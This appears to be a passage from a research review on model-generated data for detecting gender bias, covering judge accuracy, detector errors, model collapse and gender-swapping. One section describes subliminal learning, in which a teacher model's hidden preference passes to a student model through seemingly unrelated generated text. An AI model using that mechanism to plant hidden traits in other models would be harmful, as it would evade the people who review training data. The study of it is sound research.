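A judge model might also rate text from its own model family more leniently. *Play Favorites* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating such favouritism in ratings of general quality. It also found that stronger models' ratings agreed more with human ratings, and that agreement was higher for qualities that people rated consistently. People often disagree when rating gender bias.

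Eloundou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's ratings were affected by its relation to the models that wrote the text by giving the same pairs to models from other companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings and Llama 3.1 70B's had 0.84, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 0.86. If the relation had strongly affected GPT-4o's agreement with people, for better or worse, the gap should have been larger. Fifty pairs are too few to rule out a small effect, and models from different companies may still miss the same things because they learned from similar web text.

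The choice of model mattered more than the company. Claude 3 Opus reached only 0.62, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.26.

### Other tests of model judges

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that models are useful judges of gender bias on average but make many mistakes on individual texts. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two model judges with four people who labelled 100 narratives written by models that process images as well as text. The judges matched the majority label on stereotyping 78% and 80% of the time. They did better at judging which character had the higher status (82% and 86%) and worse at identifying the main character (about 69% for both). The people agreed with one another fairly well on all three questions, so unclear labels can't fully explain the judges' errors.

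*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much higher agreement. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with human evaluators on 97 of 100 pairs of explanations written for female and male users. This rate depends on how many pairs differ. If the evaluators saw no bias in 90 of them, a judge that never reported bias would still agree with them on those 90.

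In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the judge's scores rose and fell with people's, but people used a narrower range, giving higher scores than the judge to the answers it rated least biased and slightly lower scores to those it rated most biased. Such a judge can rank models or questions, but a fixed cut-off, such as "remove everything above 4", would have a different effect with the judge's scores than with people's.

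Some studies compare one model judge with another instead of with human raters. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* compared the gender differences that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B found in 19 categories of language. The correlation between the two judges was 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace human ratings. The paper also replaced words such as "woman" and "man" with neutral ones, and GPT-4o's findings hardly changed (the correlation was 0.99 for both messages and arguments). This is a good way to check that a judge responds to more than gender words, and it could be used on any detector.

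### Prompting a strong model or training a small one

In *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023) built the Multi-Grain Stereotype classifier, a small detector for assessing GPT models. They trained DistilBERT, a lighter version of BERT, on 52,751 examples from two crowdsourced collections of stereotypes. People wrote the examples, so the training data didn't come from the models that the classifier would later score.

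A classifier trained on four kinds of stereotype together was weakest on gender, with an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.81 for religion, 0.85 for professions and 0.88 for race. These scores come from test data drawn from the same source as the training data. A separate classifier trained only on gender stereotypes did worse on gender, scoring 0.66.

Wu and colleagues cut examples from their dataset just before the stereotyped word, had GPT models continue them, and scored the results. The average gender score was 0.74 for GPT-2, 0.66 for GPT-3.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4, which they interpret as a decline in bias.

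Each passage received the score of its most stereotyped sentence, so longer passages tend to score higher. If one sentence in ten gets a high score, a three-sentence passage has a 27% chance of containing one, and a ten-sentence passage has a 65% chance. The study doesn't adjust for length. It also doesn't compare the classifier's scores with human ratings of the GPT models' text, so the apparent decline could partly reflect a change in style that the classifier scores differently.

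A strong model given a careful prompt and some rated examples appears to be the most accurate detector, at least for short English texts. But a fine-tuned Phi-3-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o mini on real Italian job advertisements, and trained networks were often better at sorting sexism into specific types.

A small detector is cheaper than a strong judge when there is a lot of text to score. Eloundou and colleagues used two names per gender, which gives four pairs of answers for each prompt, and GPT-4o judged each pair twice. Doing this for all 1.1 million prompts would take almost nine million judgments for every model tested. DistilBERT can score that much text on modest hardware. For a study of 1,000 sentences, a strong judge costs little, and labelling thousands of examples to train a small detector would cost far more.

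A small detector's scores are also easier to reproduce, because anyone with a copy of its weights can run it years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. A judge model's scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o labeled nearly every difference harmful. Using an open-weight judge such as Llama 3.1 70B solves the hosting problem, and publishing the exact prompt helps with the wording problem.

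A detector's independence from the model that generated the text depends on the source of its definition of bias, not on its size. A small classifier trained on GPT-3.5's stories depends on GPT-3.5 more than a Claude or Llama judge does. Wu and colleagues' classifier is more independent than either, but it is less accurate on gender than on the other three kinds of stereotype it covers.

A strong open-weight judge from a different model family than the generator is probably the best choice for most studies of model-written text. Training a small detector makes sense when the volume of text is very large or the same measurement must be repeated for years. In either case, people should rate a random sample of the text under study. With 200 rated texts instead of OpenAI's 50, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.86 would narrow to about 0.82 to 0.89.

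## Whether the generator's own biases pass into systems trained on its text

A generator can bias a detector in at least four ways. It may never write certain stereotypes, so the detector can't learn them. It may pass on its own standard of what counts as biased. Its text may make the detector more accurate on texts about one gender than on texts about the other. Its style may also differ between text labeled biased and text labeled unbiased, so that the detector learns the style instead of the bias. There is good direct evidence for the effect of style, some for unequal accuracy on texts about women and men, and very little for the effects of missing stereotypes or the generator's standard of bias.

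### Habits of style

The clearest test of style comes from a task unrelated to detecting bias. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that crowd workers had followed to write a well-known dataset. The writer reads a description of a photo and writes three sentences: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. For "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" as the true sentence and "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the false one.

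The researchers then trained BERT to classify the sentences without seeing the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. BERT was right 72% of the time on the crowd workers' sentences and 86% to 96% on the models' sentences. GPT-4 had used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with about 44,500 false sentences, so BERT could rely on that phrase rather than on logic.

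Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 labels from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's and 93% of the crowd workers'. The problem can therefore occur even when most labels are right, so checking labels, as Wan and Chang did for their agentic and communal sentences, doesn't rule it out. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on people's, so the models seem to share some of these patterns.

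A bias dataset could have the same weakness. The poor results that Birkenmaier and colleagues got from generated sexist tweets are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. One could test a detector by hiding the part of each text that carries the bias. If the detector still correctly predicts from an opening sentence about a bakery that the rest of the story is sexist, it has learned something other than sexism.

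### Unequal accuracy for women and men

The nearest direct evidence on unequal accuracy comes from classifiers that predict a person's profession from a biography. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on real biographies mixed with ones the same model had written for six professions. Generated text made up 5% to 50% of the 3,600 training examples. Compared with training on real biographies alone, accuracy rose for men and fell for women at every share of generated text and with every kind of prompt tested.

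Li and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text contained more about men. But when the prompt didn't mention gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineer and professor, so a shortage of women in the generated text can't explain why accuracy for women fell. The content of the women's biographies may matter more than their number.

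The direction also depends on the model. A larger version of the study used GPT-4o mini and 89,600 biographies, and measured salary recommendations and hiring choices instead. Both moved in women's favour, whereas Llama had widened the salary gap in favour of men. GPT-4o mini's developers may have overcorrected for gender, and training on its own text may then have strengthened that correction.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues had Llama answer survey questions as people from four cultures might, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its average score for detecting misogyny, homophobia, insults and other bias fell as the share of generated answers in the training data grew. Its scores for spam, vulgarity, hate speech and offensive language rose at shares of 10% and 20%. Li and colleagues conclude that inherited bias harms performance on the tasks most directly about bias. Their division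 of the tasks is questionable, though, because one dataset in the group that improved consists of tweets for identifying misogyny. The survey answers also contain no labelled examples of misogyny, so the experiment provides little evidence about detectors trained on such examples.

### Missing stereotypes and borrowed standards

Generated bias datasets have gaps because GPT-3.5 repeats a few themes and chat models refuse some requests. How much these gaps harm a detector is unknown. A BERT-based detector trained on many stereotypes about women at work may recognise one about women drivers without having trained on an example, because of BERT's pretraining. A researcher could test this by removing every sentence about driving from the training data and then running the detector on human-written stereotypes about women drivers.

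Human-written datasets have gaps too. *HateBench* (2025), which tests hate-speech detectors on model-written text, points out that some human-written training sets contain no hate speech about refugees, so detectors trained on them may detect it poorly.

When the instruction or another model supplies the labels, a detector learns a model's standard of bias by design. How far that standard differs from people's is an open question. One could measure the difference by training two detectors on the same texts, one with human labels and one with the generator's, and comparing both detectors' predictions with new human labels.

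### A gap that does not exist

Unequal accuracy matters most when researchers use a detector to compare texts about women with texts about men. Suppose 10% of the texts about each gender contain a stereotype. The detector catches 90% of the stereotypes about women but only 60% of those about men, and it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts about either. For 1,000 texts about each gender, the results are:

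| | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a stereotype | 100 | 100 |
| Stereotyped texts flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 45 | 45 |
| All texts flagged | 135 | 105 |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 10.5% |

The detector measures a gap of three percentage points when the true gap is zero. A significance test wouldn't reveal this error, because with 1,000 texts per gender the gap would already be significant ($p$ is about 0.04), and more texts would only make it look more certain.

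Errors that differ by gender can create a difference or hide one, whereas equal errors can only shrink a real difference. If stereotypes occurred in 10% of texts about women and 15.5% of texts about men, this detector would report 13.5% for both.

In general, if the true rate is $\pi$, the detector catches a share $s$ of the stereotypes and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless texts, then the reported rate is

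$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

False alarms have a large effect here because most texts are harmless. Suppose the detector catches 90% of stereotypes for both genders but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts about women and 8% of those about men. This creates a false gap of 2.7 points, this time making the texts about men look worse. A three-point difference in false alarm rates therefore creates almost as large a false gap as a 30-point difference in recall.

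A researcher who knows $s$ and $f$ for each gender can correct the reported rates:

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

In the table's example, this gives 10% for both. However, estimating $s$ takes a lot of reading. For a 95% range of about ten points either side of 60%, people need roughly 100 stereotyped texts about men. If the true rate is 10%, they would have to read 1,000 texts to find that many.

Real detectors are more accurate for some groups than for others. *HateBench* reports that Google's Perspective had an F1 score of 0.933 on model-written text about Christians and 0.667 on model-written text about gay people. On human-written text, its scores ranged from 0.619 for migrant workers to 0.847 for bisexual people. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of four commercial models as hate-speech classifiers, likewise reports that their measurements are inconsistent when the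 researchers swap identities. Neither result compares women with men. Many builders of detectors never make that comparison, though Soundararajan and Delany did.

### Five rounds of training on generated biographies

If a model trains on generated text and then writes the training text for the next model, biases could build up from round to round. General quality can certainly decline this way, a process researchers call model collapse. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) describe it as a gradual loss of the ability to represent improbable events.

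A hypothetical example shows how collapse could affect gender. Suppose 2% of the mechanics a model writes about are women, and it writes 50 biographies of mechanics. The chance that none of them is a woman is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. In that case, a new model that learns about mechanics only from these biographies would have no examples of female mechanics in its training text.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows before general ability declines. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small base model, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. In each of the next five rounds, they used the model to generate a new set of biographies and then trained it on that set.

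The researchers generated the text in two ways. In the seeded version, the model was given the first 30 tokens of a real biography and continued it, so it wrote about half of the average text. In the few-shot version, it was given three real biographies and wrote a complete new one. The researchers also trained in two ways. In recursive training, the same model was repeatedly trained on its latest output. In the other version, each round of training began again from the starting model, and only the generated text changed.

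After each round, the model read human-written biographies it hadn't trained on and chose between the correct profession and one alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each profession $c$, the researchers compared recall $R$ for men and women, in percentage points, and combined the differences:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(R_{c,\text{men}} - R_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}$$

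The overall equal-opportunity gap squares the differences, which gives large ones extra weight and removes their direction. The table shows the gap beside the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. In the control, the model trained on the human-written biographies for four more rounds.

| Round | Seeded recursive: gap | MMLU | Few-shot recursive: gap | MMLU | Human text only: gap | MMLU |
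|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.1 | 13.18 | 42.1 | 13.18 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0 | 16.36 | 40.6 | 12.57 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5 | 18.82 | 38.8 | 11.31 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5 | 15.64 | 29.2 | 12.44 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8 | 13.93 | 26.9 | 12.57 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1 | 13.45 | 24.6 | – | – |

Some of the changes behind these averages match common gender stereotypes. In seeded recursive training, the gap for attorneys, with "paralegal" as the alternative, grew from 20.5 to 49 points in men's favour. The gap for nurses, with "physician" as the alternative, grew from 9 to 43 points in women's favour. The model increasingly misclassified female attorneys as paralegals and male nurses as physicians.

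### Does fairness fail first?

The results of seeded recursive training only partly support Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that fairness declines before general ability does. In the first round, the gap rose by 2.7 points and the exam score hardly changed. Over the next two rounds, the gap stayed level while the exam score dropped by more than six points. The gap then jumped to 20.37 in round four.

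Few-shot recursive training fits the claim less well. The gap peaked in round two, when the exam score had already fallen by more than three points, then fell to 13.45, almost where it had started. By the end, the model was guessing on the exam, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A shrinking gap isn't an improvement when the model is failing, because a model that guesses every answer is equally inaccurate for women and men.

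The paper also cites perplexity (lower is normally better), which fell from 16.07 to 10.55 in seeded recursive training even as the gap grew. But the researchers measured it on each round's own training data. A model can easily predict its own repetitive text, so perplexity is expected to fall during a collapse. Measuring it on the same unseen human biographies every round would have been more informative.

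The control provides much better support for the paper's main concern. After four extra rounds of training on human text, the exam score had fallen to 34.6, almost as low as the 33.8 after four rounds of seeded recursive training, so most of the lost ability in that version probably came from training on only biographies. But the gap was 12.57 with human text and 20.37 with generated text, so the extra bias came with the generated text rather than the extra training.

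Bias grew most clearly without much loss of ability when each round of training began again from the starting model. With few-shot text, the gap reached 19.66 in round four, while the exam score was still 39.4 and accuracy on professions had risen to 83%. Fairness can therefore decline before ability does, but it didn't in every version of the experiment.

The exact figures are less reliable than the general rise. In seeded recursive training, the gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in women's favour in round four to 24 points in men's favour in round five. The gap for physicians rose from 5 points in round three to 44 in round four, then fell to 12. If it had stayed at 5, the overall gap in round four would have been 18.6 instead of 20.37. Several training runs per version would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

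Other measures of bias also moved in opposite directions. During seeded recursive training, a measure that compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped sentences about different genders doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. In a test with pairs of sentences, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about bias detectors. The researchers trained Qwen to write biographies, without labels for bias, and then used it to classify professions. A detector also normally trains on generated text once, not five times in a row, so the first round is the most relevant. In that round, the gap rose from 13.18 to between 15.84 and 17.51 across the four versions.

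### Three rounds of prompting without retraining

Bias doesn't always grow when a model works from its own output. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025), Google's chat model Gemma 2 2B wrote five new instructions from each instruction it received, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse." Starting from 50 instructions, it produced 250, then 1,250, then 6,250, with no retraining at any point.

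The three starting sets of instructions had low, medium and high bias. Each instruction was turned into a vector representing its meaning and compared with the average vectors of male-associated and female-associated instructions. It counted as biased if it was much closer to one average than to the other. The share of biased instructions rose 36% in the low-bias set, from 0.080 to 0.109. It fell 26% in the other two, from 0.180 to 0.134 in the medium-bias set and from 0.273 to 0.203 in the high-bias set.

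Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has its own level of bias, between about 0.11 and 0.13, and that its output moves towards this level from either side. One can write this as

$$b_{t+1} = b^* + k\,(b_t - b^*)$$

where $b_t$ is the bias in round $t$, $b^*$ is the model's own level, and $k$ is the share of the distance that remains after each round.

The results fit this only loosely. If $b^*$ is 0.12, the low-bias set moved most of the way there in one round, while the high-bias set had moved less than halfway after three. The 36% rise also depends on very few instructions. The starting value of 0.080 means that four of the 50 instructions were biased. If five had been biased, the rise would have been 9%.

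A second measure, which counted how often instructions with a pronoun and an occupation paired them in the stereotyped way, gave different results. Bias rose by 71% in the low-bias set and by 24% in the medium one, and hardly changed in the high one (−1%). The model may still move towards a particular level of bias, but by this measure that level is well above half, and the medium set approached it from below rather than from above.

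These results are compatible with those of Proskurina and colleagues. Gemma stayed the same, so its tendencies could bias every set of instructions in the same way. Qwen changed each time it trained on its own text, so there was less reason to expect its bias to settle at a fixed level.

### Gender-swapped text

Kattamuri and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by adding a gender-swapped version of each gendered instruction, so that "female engineer" would appear alongside "male engineer". The share of biased instructions was higher with the swaps than without them, though not significantly. But a "downstream" score, based on a small classifier trained on the generated instructions, fell by 91%, from an average of 0.207 to 0.018.

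The two measures disagree because the first counts gendered instructions, while the second is sensitive to the balance between male and female ones. Suppose 10 of 100 instructions are strongly male and the rest are neutral. Adding 10 female counterparts raises the strongly gendered share from 10% to 18% (20 of 110), but male and female instructions are now balanced.

The 91% fall is doubtful evidence of fairer behaviour, though the researchers interpret it that way. The small classifier predicts whether an instruction is male-associated or female-associated, and its score is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. If these are averages, as scores this close to zero suggest, they will mostly reflect how many instructions of each kind the classifier trained on. Swapping makes those counts nearly equal, so the score has to fall. Without swapping, the score was highest (0.424)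 for the starting set with the least bias and lowest (0.057) for the set with the most, which is odd for a measure of unfairness.

Swapping could still help a bias detector. If every text about a woman has a counterpart about a man with the same label, the detector can't use gender to predict the label. Kraft and colleagues got a similar benefit by balancing female and male subjects in their German training sentences.

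Some labels should change when the gender in a text is swapped. "She was too emotional to run the company" repeats a stereotype about women, but the same sentence with "he" doesn't. Giving both sentences the same label would teach a stereotype detector that both are stereotypes. People therefore need to reread the swapped texts, unless the label clearly doesn't depend on gender.

In *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write sentences about pairs of occupations, then swapped the pronouns to make counterparts with the same correct answer. In "The doctor gave the nurse a gift since it's his birthday", for example, the pronoun refers to the nurse whether it is "his" or "her". A model that changes its answer when the pronoun is swapped is relying on gender. The dataset has 31,756 human-annotated examples and is for testing models, but the same method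 could produce training pairs.

Swapping the genders in a text addresses only the unequal treatment of women and men. Both versions keep the phrases the generator uses most often, and a stereotype that the generator never writes will be missing from both.

### Subliminal learning

A model can pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student often came to prefer the same animal. If gender bias could spread this way, removing biased sentences from a dataset wouldn't be enough to stop it.

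The original results suggested that the teacher and the student had to come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires much the same shift, and with it the love of owls. The shared base model matters because the same direction would mean something else in a different model.

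More recent evidence shows that the effect can occur without a shared base, though a shared base makes it much stronger and more common. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared many pairs of small base models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. Their median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training text, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, they were 14% and 2.5 points.

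The effect was more even across models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Datasets of generated sentences don't normally include these probabilities, so the weaker results from finished text are more relevant to detectors.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction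 that the model receives before the user's message. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training and in 13% when tested without one, compared with 9% before training.

Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern for a typical bias detector. A BERT detector trained on GPT-3.5's stories has a different base model and architecture from its generator. It also learns to predict a label, whereas the students in these experiments learned to predict the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, so it is unknown whether gender stereotypes spread this way. The risk is greater when a model trains on text from its own family, as Llama did in Li and colleagues' study. Even there, the visible content of the biographies could explain the results without any hidden signal.

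### Different models for writing and judging

One proposed safeguard is to use one model family to write the text and another to judge it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for audits of hiring software that use generated CVs. If the same family writes and ranks the CVs, it may favour its own style, and researchers could mistake this for bias towards a group of applicants. The recommendation is sensible, but the paper does not compare audits with and without the split.

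Using a judge from a different model family than the generator could also improve a bias detector's training data. When GPT-3.5 is asked for a biased story but fails to write one, the judge can correct the label. It can't add stereotypes that GPT-3.5 never writes, and its labels reflect its own standard of bias. Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either, since Proebsting and Poliak found the same habits in models from three companies.

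Using several model families to generate the training text could make a detector less dependent on one model's phrases, but only if each family writes both biased and unbiased texts. Otherwise the detector could succeed just by telling the families' styles apart.

A direct test would need two generators and two judges, with each judge labelling both generators' texts. Researchers could then train a detector on each of the four resulting training sets and compare the detectors on the same human-written, human-labelled texts about women and men. If the detectors differed mainly by generator, the problem would be in the generated text, and if they differed mainly by judge, it would be in the labels. If all four made the same mistakes, switching between these model families wouldn't help, and the training data would need more human-written text or human labels.
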